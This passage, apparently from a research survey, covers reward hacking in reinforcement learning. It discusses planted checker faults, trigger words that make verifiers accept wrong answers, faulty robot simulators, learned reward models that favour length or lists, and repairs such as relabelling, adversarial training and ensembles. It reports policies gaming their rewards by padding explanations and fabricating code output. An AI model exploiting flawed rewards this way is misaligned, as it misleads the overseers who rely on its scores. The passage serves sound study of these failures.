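Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program in another software framework and ran it in eight more configurations with two language models. The sufficiency fault reduced the gold reward in all ten new comparisons, and in seven the reduction was more than twice its standard error. Padding appeared again, and the proxy reward exceeded the gold reward by 0.14 to 0.31 in every configuration, old and new. The recall-only fault also led to padding again and did more damage than the sufficiency fault under the same settings (0.122 versus 0.083).

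The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency fault lowered gold reward by 0.218 points in the original runs, but by between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested several possible explanations, including the number of trained parameters, the model's numerical precision and the length of training, but none accounted for the difference. Only giving the weaker of the two models more preparatory training had the predicted effect, raising the damage from 0.017 to 0.087. It seems that a policy must be fairly competent before it can exploit this fault, but what determines the amount of damage after that is unknown.

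In the replication, two different faults also led to nearly the same loss. With the second seed, the outcome-only reward lost 0.094 points and sufficiency lost 0.093, even though the outcome-only reward's proxy score stayed at the maximum and most steps gave no signal.

The researchers also had the policies trained on invented rules explain decisions under five public sets of real access rules. The policy trained on the sufficiency fault still padded its explanations, yet it had the highest average score, 0.779, compared with 0.728 for the model before any training. The difference was within the margin of error. The scoring formula combines precision and recall, and near-perfect recall made up for the irrelevant citations. An exact gold reward has no calculation errors, but people still have to choose its formula, and that formula may not penalise what they dislike.

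### Planting a trigger word

None of these seven faults resembles the string model, which ranks ordinary answers correctly but gives a huge score to one odd string. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted a closer match in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Their policies solved long sums with decimals, which a program can check exactly. The damaged checker also accepted any response that contained a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong.

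The result depended on the word. When it was "Certainly", the policy began its responses with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but once nearly every response passed, the reward gave it no further incentive to improve. When the word was "python", the policy wrote what looked like computer code and made up the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for the intact checker.

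Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many short phrases. Common phrases led to collapse if they usually appeared in wrong answers and to a plateau if they usually appeared in right ones. Rarer phrases that went with wrong answers tended to disappear, because the checker still rewarded correct answers and the policy moved towards those. A planted fault can therefore leave no signature. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result after planting eight biases in model judges, two of which the policies never exploited.

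Even the rarer phrases appeared in 5–15% of the original model's responses, whereas the odd string in the string model appears in one output in 10,000. So the experiment doesn't show how often reinforcement learning would find a fault that unusual.

They also found that a checker with fewer errors can do more harm. One damaged checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. Accuracy stopped improving early but did not collapse. Another accepted wrong answers on one side only, which halved the range it wrongly accepted. The results were worse, probably because one-sided errors push the policy consistently towards answers that are too high or too low.

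### Planted faults in a robot's simulator

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, planted faults in a system that chooses a robot's next move. At each decision, a fixed policy proposes n short action sequences, and a physics simulator predicts the result of each over the next five control steps. The score weights safety and task progress equally, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence. The whole study takes place in simulation, so an intact copy of the simulator can supply the gold reward.

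The researchers used three faults. One added random errors to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction. The other two made the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly to commands. They then raised n from 1 to 75.

| 60 task cases, ten attempts each | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| n = 75, intact simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |
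| n = 75, average of the three faults | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, the faults removed much of the benefit of a larger search but did not make the robot worse than it was with no search. Some groups of tasks did get worse. On the hardest tasks involving human safety, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. Khattar and colleagues selected such groups after seeing the results, although this decline persisted when they ran more attempts (77% to 64%). The average proxy reward also fell, so this was not a simple case of overoptimisation.

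A clearer example is a task in which the robot had to place a frying pan. With the position errors, raising n from 5 to 75 increased the proxy reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while the gold reward of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task with these errors, but it reached a 100% success rate with the intact simulator.

Khattar and colleagues divide the unsafe actions that the system selected into two groups. In an *accepted* unsafe choice, the simulator correctly predicted the safety violation, but the action's progress score outweighed the penalty. This is closer to a semantic failure because the trade-off between progress and safety is not what people want, and it can happen even with a perfect simulator. In a *missed* unsafe choice, the simulator wrongly predicted no violation. This is closer to a structural failure because search has found an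 action whose score is mistaken.

To isolate the missed choices, the researchers used saved decisions from the runs with position errors. They discarded every action the faulty simulator had predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining action with the best progress score. Any unsafe action that remained was one the simulator had missed. The number of decisions with such an action rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. Part of this rise may have come from 268 decisions that were left out at n = 5 because no action looked safe, but were brought back in at larger values of n. The other two faults don't have this problem, and their missed choices also rose with n, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

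A stricter safety rule would not remove the missed choices, because it would rely on the same faulty predictions. The split is possible only because the score has separate parts for safety and progress. A reward model for language usually produces a single number, so researchers cannot tell whether the model missed a flaw or detected it but gave other qualities more weight.

### A learned reward on mathematics problems

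Nearly all the damaged rewards so far have been programs. An informal experiment on mathematics problems used a learned reward but kept an answer key as an exact check. A small language model wrote many solutions to each problem. The learned reward, a second network trained on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, then chose the solution it scored highest out of n. As n increased, the share of chosen solutions with the right final answer often rose and then fell.

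The answer key supplied both the training labels and the final check, so neither wrong labels nor a mistaken gold model can explain the decline. But nobody planted the fault in this network, so its cause is as uncertain as in the experiments with a learned gold model.

The second part of the experiment did plant a fault, by making the reward slightly hostile. It combined the scores of a weak judge and a much stronger one:

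reward = (1 − ε) × weak judge's score − ε × strong judge's score.

When ε is zero, this is just the weak judge. As ε rose slightly above zero, the share of correct answers fell sharply, while the weak judge's score for the chosen solutions barely changed. This probably happened because the weak judge rated many solutions almost equally, so a tiny penalty on good reasoning could decide between them. A reward model can therefore match its training signal closely and still select much worse outputs. This is an extreme case, because ordinary training has no obvious reason to produce a penalty aimed so precisely at correct answers.

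### From a signature to a cause

A planted fault is simpler than one a network acquires in training. It is usually the only fault present, it follows a rule the experimenter wrote, and it applies the same way everywhere. Egashira and colleagues note that real verifiers may have several interacting faults. A reward model could have a mild preference for padding, some noise and a few stray high scores at once, and no experiment here shows what signature that mixture would leave.

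Faults that nobody planted can behave differently from planted ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model to write programs, using a public set of tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained a second version on the same tasks with a much larger set of tests. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The model didn't rely on the faults more as training went on, and it had already been writing the same kinds of wrong program before training. Perhaps the gaps in the tests were too scattered for it to learn a general trick. Zhang used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, so larger models might still learn to exploit such gaps.

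Different causes can also produce the same result. Arunkumar and colleagues saw the gold reward collapse to 0.401 in a run on the *intact* reward, using an earlier version of their training program that did not limit the size of each update. Without that run, they might have blamed similar collapses entirely on the planted faults. A rise in the gold reward can be misleading too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards improved a Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why, and one proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark's problems.

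Suppose a policy trained against a learned reward model begins to pad its explanations with irrelevant reasons. This matches the signature of the sufficiency fault, so we can reasonably suspect that the reward model puts too little weight on precision. But the signature doesn't show why. The labellers may have preferred longer lists of reasons, in which case correcting the labels would help. Or they may have judged every pair correctly, but the data contained no heavily padded explanations, in which case the reward model would need new examples.

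## Relabelling with clean preferences and widening the data

Correcting the labels and collecting new examples change the data in different ways, so researchers learn more about the cause if they try one at a time. The table covers four such repairs, with the network, training procedure and optimiser held fixed.

| Change to the data | If the failure disappears | If the failure remains |
|---|---|---|
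| Correct labels on the same pairs | Errors in the old labels contributed to it | Wrong labels are not the whole cause |
| More pairs of the same kind from the same labellers | The reward model had too little data | A small dataset is a less likely cause |
| Labelled outputs from the optimised policy | The old data had too little coverage | The new labels are too few or also wrong, or the cause lies elsewhere |
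| Pairs that differ in only one property | That property was affecting the scores | The scores probably depend on something else |

Correct labels on the same pairs should fix the tone model, as long as some pairs compare a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one. They should do little for the string model, because its training pairs probably never included the odd string. So if correct labels change nothing, it is less likely that the labellers taught the reward model the wrong goal.

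More pairs from the same labellers would contain the same preference for confident answers, so a reward model that has learned to favour a confident tone should keep doing so. If the failure shrinks as these pairs are added, it becomes less likely that the model misunderstood its goal.

Training on labelled outputs from the optimised policy could repair both models, because these outputs include the overconfident answers and the odd string. This may be the most useful repair in practice, but we could infer little about the cause from its success. If the original labellers label these outputs, success does show that they can recognise the fault when they see it, which makes it less likely that they wanted the wrong thing.

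Pairs that differ in only one property can test whether that property caused the failure. To test tone, researchers could write a confident and a hesitant version of each answer and label each version as preferred half the time. The loss on such pairs is lowest when both versions get the same score. If the policy still fails after retraining, tone was probably not the cause.

### Three robot tasks with perfect labels

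The feeding robot comes from what Tien and colleagues describe as the first systematic study of reward models that learn the wrong thing from preferences. Their main experiment gave the reward model every advantage, including perfectly correct labels. They used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. Feeding is the task with the spoon, and in Itch Scratching a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a programmed true reward. The experiment had four steps:

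1. The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. This produced recorded attempts that ranged from expert to useless.
2. They compared each of 324 attempts with every other one, which makes 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs. The true reward decided each label.
3. They trained a small reward network on these pairs and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other attempts.
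4. They trained a new policy on the learned reward and compared it with a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The researchers scored both policies with the learned reward to check whether the low success rate only meant that reinforcement learning had failed to find high-scoring behaviour. In Reacher, the policy that usually failed scored 45.0 and the one that usually succeeded scored 3.4. Reinforcement learning had therefore found behaviour that the learned reward scored highly, and the fault was in the reward itself. The other two tasks gave the same result.

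HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, shows why this check is necessary. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 86% for the policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward still ranked the two policies correctly, giving the better one 816 points and the worse one 191, so the optimiser caused the low success rate. The success rates alone would have suggested another faulty reward model.

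In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Recorded attempts with faster joints tended to have slightly higher rewards, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm on ordinary attempts, where the network correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach. But spinning made the joints move so fast that even this small weight produced a very high score.

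In Feeding, the network scored the signed distance between spoon and mouth incorrectly. Tien and colleagues measured how the score responded to small changes in each input. The effect of the signed distance stayed nearly constant throughout an attempt, whereas under a correct reward it would change direction once the spoon passed the mouth. The network for Itch Scratching had a similar error and also rewarded movement in two of the robot's joints, so the robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch.

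Labelling errors cannot explain any of these failures, although each mistaken rule, like the tone model's, is easy to put into words.

### More data, fewer inputs and larger networks

Tien and colleagues also trained reward networks on smaller sets of the same kind of pairs. The table shows how often the resulting policies succeeded.

| Labelled pairs | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
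| 780 | 4.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| 7,140 | 5.3% | 43.7% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |

More data helped a great deal in Feeding, perhaps because the larger sets included a few more attempts in which the spoon went past the mouth. In the other two tasks, 67 times as many pairs made little difference.

Removing irrelevant inputs worked much better in Reacher. The true reward there depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. Success rose almost in proportion to the number of these distractor features the researchers removed. The same change didn't help in Feeding, where the network had misused a relevant input.

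A larger reward network did not reliably help. In one comparison, the researchers used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations. The extra capacity improved the network's fit to the data but worsened its extrapolation. The larger network was closer than the smaller one to the true reward on the recorded attempts (0.210 versus 0.233), but further from it on the situations that came up during reinforcement learning (0.707 versus 0.598).

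The researchers then added noise to the labels. One simulated labeller chose between attempts with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it mostly made mistakes on attempts of similar quality, and it mislabelled just under 3% of pairs. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse, and adding more noisy pairs seemed to worsen the problem. In Feeding, the reward trained on noisy labels was slightly closer to the true reward on recorded attempts than the one trained on clean labels (a distance of 0.136 versus 0.165), but further from it during reinforcement learning (0.164 versus 0.130).

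Cleaning such labels can help even though the labeller had the right goal, as with the random flips in the gold-model experiments. If the policy improves after developers correct their labels, they need to check whether the old errors favoured some property, such as length or confidence. If the errors were scattered, the improvement is not evidence of a semantic failure.

### Choosing better comparisons from recorded data

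In offline preference learning, all the comparisons come from a fixed set of recorded attempts, so the learned reward can include a property that happens to accompany success in those recordings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* tests this with six small grid-world tasks that deliberately include such properties.

In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded agents mostly go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, success coincides with a position or colour during training. For example, the door the agent must reach is usually in the upper wall during training but can be in any wall during testing.

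The researchers compared ordinary preference learning with a method that chooses which attempts to label. At each step, the method picks the attempt whose place in the ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the network's weights. It then inserts that attempt into a ranking of all those chosen so far, so every pair of attempts with different ranks gets a label. Both methods were allowed the same number of comparisons.

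In a water task with lava to avoid, the new method raised the average reward from 8.70 to 17.65 and reduced the standard deviation across five random seeds from 12.83 to 1.97. Ordinary learning had done well with some seeds and learned the coincidence with others. The new method had the higher average on all six tasks, but the difference was negligible in the task with the doors, where every method did badly. With only five seeds, the statistical evidence is fairly weak.

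This method adds no new behaviour to the data, so it can only find counterexamples that are already there, such as an agent that stops in the wrong place and leaves the water still. If the feeding robot's data included no attempt from behind the head, this method could not supply one.

### How clean labels can still reward length

Even a very large set of correct labels can produce a wrong rule if the reward model cannot measure the right property exactly. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrates this with a simulation. A hidden factor, user engagement, raises both the quality of a response's content and its length. People's ratings depend only on content:

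rating = 2 × content + random noise.

The reward model has two inputs, the exact length and an imperfect reading of the content. When Fokoué fitted the ratings by linear regression, length received a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect was zero.

If two responses have the same content reading, the longer one probably has better content, because length and content quality tend to rise together. Its reading is therefore more likely to be too low, so adding a bonus for length makes the prediction more accurate.

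A short calculation shows what the weight depends on. Let content and length each have a variance of 1, let ρ be the correlation between them, and let s² be the variance of the error in the content reading. With enough data, regression gives

weight on length = 2ρs² / (1 + s² − ρ²),

weight on content reading = 2(1 − ρ²) / (1 + s² − ρ²).

For example, a correlation of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.5 give weights of 0.53 and 1.12. Using length reduces the average squared error in predicting quality by about 16%, so a reward model that ignored length would do worse on ordinary responses. But a policy can add three standard deviations of length without improving the content, which raises the proxy reward by 1.6 points and leaves the gold reward unchanged.

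Neither formula includes the noise in the ratings or the number of examples. Perfectly clean labels would therefore leave both weights unchanged, and more data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the wrong weight more precise.

The weight on length would also fall to zero if the reward model could read content exactly, because s² would then be zero. Researchers could also weaken the link between length and content by adding responses whose length varies at random. If these made up half the data, the correlation would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and the weight on length from 0.53 to 0.21. The weight would reach zero only if they made up all the data, so a modest number of balanced examples may reduce a bias without removing it.

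Fokoué's own remedy adjusts statistically for length, which reduces the weight on length to about zero. Researchers have to know beforehand that length should not count. This is often unclear for real responses, since an answer may be longer because it contains something useful.

The simulation is far simpler than a language model, and it doesn't show how much of any real length bias arises this way. But the condition it depends on seems common. A reward model that cannot check whether a medical answer is right can fit its training data better by relying on length, tone or formatting, and correct labels alone would not prevent this.

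### Labelling the policy's own outputs

Because training moves a policy away from the original data, developers often repeat the whole cycle, labelling outputs from the latest policy and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues derived a formula for how much this should help. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. In their reinforcement learning experiments with a single reward model, the gold reward was close to

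R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that they fitted to the results. The β term produces the eventual decline. Now suppose that the policy covers the same distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same curve, the total is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Relabelling over k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward, compared with one round. With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, the gold reward is 3.1 after one round and 7.3 after four.

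The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once k was large enough to make each round very short. The formula is also very optimistic, because each round repeats the same curve from a new starting point. Four rounds would raise the highest achievable gold reward fourfold, and each further round would add the same amount again.

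Under the formula, relabelling has no effect on errors captured by α, which Gao and colleagues associate with noise in the proxy. They expected similar behaviour when a reward model relies on length, which correlates with quality because the two share a cause. But the formula gives this result because it assumes that α is constant. New labels on long, empty responses might well correct the model's reliance on length, and the formula cannot show whether they would.

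Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later ran four such rounds. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their proxies had 70 million. In each round, they took 1,000 instructions and labelled a pair of the latest policy's responses to each. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed over the rounds. At KL divergences above about 200, the gold reward fell below zero for the first policy but stayed above zero for policies from the fourth round. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

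These shrinking gains do not fit the formula, although the experiment is not an exact test of it. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting from the original policy in every round, whereas the formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy. When they continued from the previous policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. But they trained for a fixed 6,000 steps per round, and the benefit in the formula depends on switching to a new reward model before training on the old one has done much damage.

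The same experiment helps separate the effect of labelling the policy's outputs from the effect of adding more data. In some runs, each new reward model learned from all the pairs so far, so the dataset grew from 1,000 pairs to 4,000. In others, it learned only from the latest 1,000. The growing dataset gave the best results, as the gold-model study would suggest, but the runs with a fixed 1,000 pairs also did much better than the first round, so labels on the optimised policy's outputs helped even when the dataset did not grow.

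Tien and colleagues had less success with their robots. Over 50 rounds, they took 10 new attempts from the latest policy, labelled them with the true reward and added them to the data. The reward model's test error was very low, yet the policies performed poorly. This was a preliminary experiment, and the researchers kept training the same policy and reward network instead of restarting them. The poor result may partly reflect how hard it is to retrain a policy that has overoptimised, given what happened when Wolf and colleagues did not restart theirs.

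### Whether a repair taught the concept or patched an exploit

Suppose researchers label a few hundred attempts in which the spoon goes behind the patient's head. They retrain the reward model, and the robot now feeds the patient properly. The network may have learned to score attempts by the spoon's distance from the mouth. Or it may have kept the signed difference and learned one exception, a low score for anything behind the head. Both rules fit all the old and new labels, but they could give different scores to a spoon held high above the mouth if no labelled attempt shows one.

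Researchers can test for this by searching again for exploits of a kind that the new data do not contain. A careful version would have five steps:

1. Search for exploits of the original reward model and sort them by kind.
2. Add labelled examples of some kinds to the training data and hold back the rest.
3. Retrain the reward model. Also train a control on the same number of extra ordinary pairs.
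4. Search both for exploits, using at least one method that played no part in the first search.
5. Judge the results by the gold reward and compare them with the kinds in the training data.

If the held-back exploits also stop working, the new labels probably taught the reward model something general. If only the exploits in the training data stop working, the relabelling fixed only those exploits. The control shows how much of any improvement came from having more data.

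In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version of this test while training policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. Every five training steps, a separate language model read 32 responses with their scores and looked for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favour. Without correction, about 60% of the counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

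Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the habits this search had found, but that did not prevent reward hacking. Even with the retrained model, policies did better when their training also penalized each habit as the search found it. When reward hacking persists after a repair, the old habits may have survived the new labels or the policy may have found new ones, so the fifth step compares the kinds of exploit.

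The result also doesn't show which kind of failure the reward model had. Whether it slightly favoured many wrong properties or gave many stray high scores, a policy could move on to an exploit that the new labels did not cover. Some of these habits are hard to correct with any label, because beginning one reply with "Okay" is harmless and a reward model that scores one reply at a time, like the gold model for stories, cannot detect repetition across replies.

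Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, report a more successful repair. They trained a policy to find responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored low. They paired about 1,000 of these with ordinary responses, labelled the ordinary response as the better one in each pair, added the pairs to the data, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked. Ordinary reinforcement learning could also run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

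The failure of the original attack shows only that the retrained model resists that attack. The longer training runs are better evidence because they use a different kind of search, but they do not show what would happen with even more training. The attack also looks for disagreement between two reward models, so although it is well suited to finding stray high scores, it is poorly suited to finding a wrong goal that both models share. In the synthetic experiments, the two models differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. If both had learned from their labels to favour confident answers, the attack would have had little reason to select such answers.

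Bukharin and colleagues also show how much such a test depends on the strength of the search. For each of the 128 test prompts, their attack found a response that the reward model, before any repair, wrongly ranked above another. A policy trained for too long against the same reward model did so for only 7.6%. Researchers who used only the weaker search might have thought that the reward model needed little repair.

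*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a reward model's own scores to generate responses that the model scores wrongly, such as good responses with low scores, and adds them to the training data. The paper reports greater robustness on two preference datasets without a loss of quality. This is encouraging, but a reward model could resist the errors that this method generates without having learned the right concept.

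*RRM* (2024) widens the data without first looking for exploits. Bukharin and colleagues describe the method as comparing responses to a prompt with responses taken from other prompts. Responses from other prompts can vary in length and formatting, so these properties should be less useful for predicting the labels on the added pairs. An improvement would be better evidence of a general repair, since nobody chose the new pairs to match known exploits. But the final training set had 2.4 million examples, so a comparison with the original model would also have to account for the size of the training set.

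### When a repair fails

A repair can fail even when the new labels are correct and cover the right outputs, because more labels cannot supply an input that the reward model lacks. In one version of the Feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, so it could track the spoon but not detect spills. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The task was still possible without this information, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts.

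In Itch Scratching, the labels expressed the right goal and the inputs contained all the necessary information, but the reward model still did not learn from them what counted as a scratch. A scratch requires the tool to touch the right place, move a minimum distance from the last contact and press gently enough. More data, larger networks and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a successful policy. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred.

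If a failure persists after relabelling, it may have a cause other than a brittle score surface. To narrow down the cause, researchers can check whether the retrained reward model correctly ranks held-out examples of the old exploit. If it doesn't, there may have been too few new examples, or the model may lack an input or be unable to learn the concept. If it does, researchers can use the new reward model to score the failed policy and a known good one, as Tien and colleagues did. A higher score for the good policy points to a problem with the optimiser, while a higher score for the failed policy means that it is exploiting another fault in the reward model.

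## Retraining the reward model from different starting points

Researchers can retrain a reward model on the same labels with different random choices and check whether the new copy makes the same mistake.

Most reward models start as a language model pretrained to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which is then fine-tuned on the labelled comparisons. Both stages involve random choices controlled by a seed. The pretraining seed sets the starting weights of the whole network and can also affect which documents it learns from. The fine-tuning seed typically sets the order of the comparisons and the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score.

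A full replication has five steps:

1. Train several copies on the same comparisons, changing only the fine-tuning seed. If the budget allows, train more copies from separate pretraining runs.
2. Check that the copies predict held-out preferences about equally well.
3. Search one copy for exploits and confirm them with the gold reward.
4. Score those exploits with all the other copies.
5. Repeat the search on each copy in turn, in case the first was unusual.

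### How much of an exploit survives

The copies may use different scales, so their raw scores are not comparable. To measure an exploit's excess reward, researchers can pair it with an ordinary output for the same prompt that has the same gold reward. The excess is the exploit's proxy score minus the ordinary output's score, divided by the standard deviation of that copy's scores for ordinary outputs. If a copy scored both outputs correctly, the excess would be zero. Then

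surviving share = average excess in the other copies / excess in the searched copy.

In this invented example, the researchers searched copy A and scored what they found with four others.

| Exploit | A | B | C | D | E | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong answer | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 90% |
| Odd string | 10.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Needless list | 4.0 | 4.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 50% |

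For the confident answer, the other four copies have an average excess of 2.7, which is 90% of 3.0. For the needless list, two copies make all of the error and two make none, but the share would also be 50% if every copy made half of it. Researchers should therefore report the individual values too.

It helps to split copy j's score for an output y into three parts:

r_j(y) = g(y) + s(y) + e_j(y),

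where g is the gold reward, s is the error that all copies share, and e_j is copy j's own error. If the other copies' own errors average out to zero, the surviving share is roughly s / (s + e_A). Even a fully shared error will usually come out a little below 100%, because a search of copy A favours outputs for which A's own error happens to be high.

A share near zero means that the data did not determine the score, since the same comparisons produced a high score in one copy and ordinary scores in the rest. A share near 100% means that the error comes from something the copies have in common, and what they have in common depends on what the researchers varied.

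| What differs between copies | Where a shared error could come from |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Labels, gaps in coverage, the pretrained model, the architecture |
| Pretraining run | Labels, gaps in coverage, the architecture, the source of the pretraining text |
| Family of language model | Labels, gaps in coverage, anything most language models have in common |

### Copies that agree until optimisation

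Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned every version with five random seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. On ordinary data, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models correctly predicted an average of 71.4% of held-out preferences, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

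The researchers next used one copy to choose the best of n summaries and scored its choices with the others. A single random summary had an average score of 0.673. These are the results for the largest reward models at n = 64, with shares calculated from the published averages:

| Scored by | Average score | Gain over one random summary | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy that chose | 2.881 | 2.208 | 100% |
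| Copies with another fine-tuning seed | 2.631 | 1.958 | 89% |
| Copies from another pretraining run | 2.349 | 1.676 | 76% |

These percentages overstate how much of the error remains, because part of the gain is real quality that every copy should reward. If 60% of the gain were real, about 72% of the rest would remain with a new fine-tuning seed and 40% with a new pretraining run. With or without this adjustment, copies from the same pretrained model share errors that copies from other pretraining runs do not.

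The 76% share is almost the same at n = 2 as at n = 64, as we would expect if each copy's own errors were normally distributed noise. If the errors came from a few enormous stray scores, the share should fall as the search grew and found more of them. But a search of 64 summaries would rarely include anything as unusual as the string model's odd string.

The copies also disagreed about which summary was best. When choosing from 64 summaries, two copies from the same pretrained model picked the same one 43% of the time, compared with 26% for copies from different pretraining runs. Reinforcement learning made the copies' rankings diverge further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

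Reward models with similar accuracy can give the same answer very different scores, even on ordinary data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) independently trained ten scoring layers on a shared foundation and compared their scores for the same benchmark answers. Both the scores and the gaps between accepted and rejected answers varied substantially, so the layers differed by more than a constant offset.

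Most of this ordinary disagreement seems to be harmless noise. Bukharin and colleagues compared two copies trained from different seeds. On ordinary responses, the size of the disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold reward (−0.05). On responses from their attack, the correlation was −0.70, so responses with more disagreement tended to be worse. But because the attack searches for disagreement, its exploits were almost certain to have a low surviving share.

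There is similar evidence for language models that act as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36–0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models. Even so, changing the seed changed many of the errors.

### What ensembles remove

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so its results also show which errors the members share. If k copies have independent errors of equal variance, averaging their scores divides the variance of those errors by k but leaves the shared error s unchanged. The shared error also cancels when we subtract one copy's score from another's. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, such an error shifts the average without causing any disagreement among the copies.

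Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models fine-tuned with different seeds in their version of the gold-model experiment. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

With best-of-n, taking the lowest score among the copies or penalising disagreement between them prevented any visible overoptimisation. Averaging their scores did so only with clean labels. When the researchers mislabelled 25% of the pairs, the gold reward still fell under averaging, because one copy's very high score can pull up the average. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. All five copies had learned from the same mislabelled pairs, so the larger gain probably means that noisy labels make the scores depend more on chance.

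Some overoptimisation remained under reinforcement learning, even with the two cautious methods. If the lowest of five scores keeps rising while the gold reward falls, all five copies must share the error of overrating the policy's outputs. With these methods, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the decline with little loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

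Eisenstein and colleagues had less success using human labels. When their largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, a larger evaluator model preferred the pick to a summary from the original policy 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% for an ensemble of pretraining runs. But with their smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 made the summaries worse even for an ensemble of pretraining runs. The evaluator's average score fell from −0.34 to −0.82 for that ensemble and from −0.46 to −1.78 for single reward models. The evaluator had trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have missed errors it shared with them. A separate language model that had not trained on that data found more reward hacking.

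The ensembles also did not prevent five habits. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the original post. Policies trained to write factually consistent news summaries made them shorter and included fewer numbers. In the dialogue task, policies trained on three of the five ensemble members, and on the ensemble itself, came to format about half of their answers as lists.

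Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour them. Yet reward models from separate pretraining runs shared the habit of favouring lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models extrapolate in the same wrong way on outputs far from the training data. If so, labelled examples of needless lists might correct the habit, even though the original labels showed no preference for lists.

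### Values inherited from the base model

A base model is the language model that developers turn into a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied its influence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They scored every word or word fragment in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a reward model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one based on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

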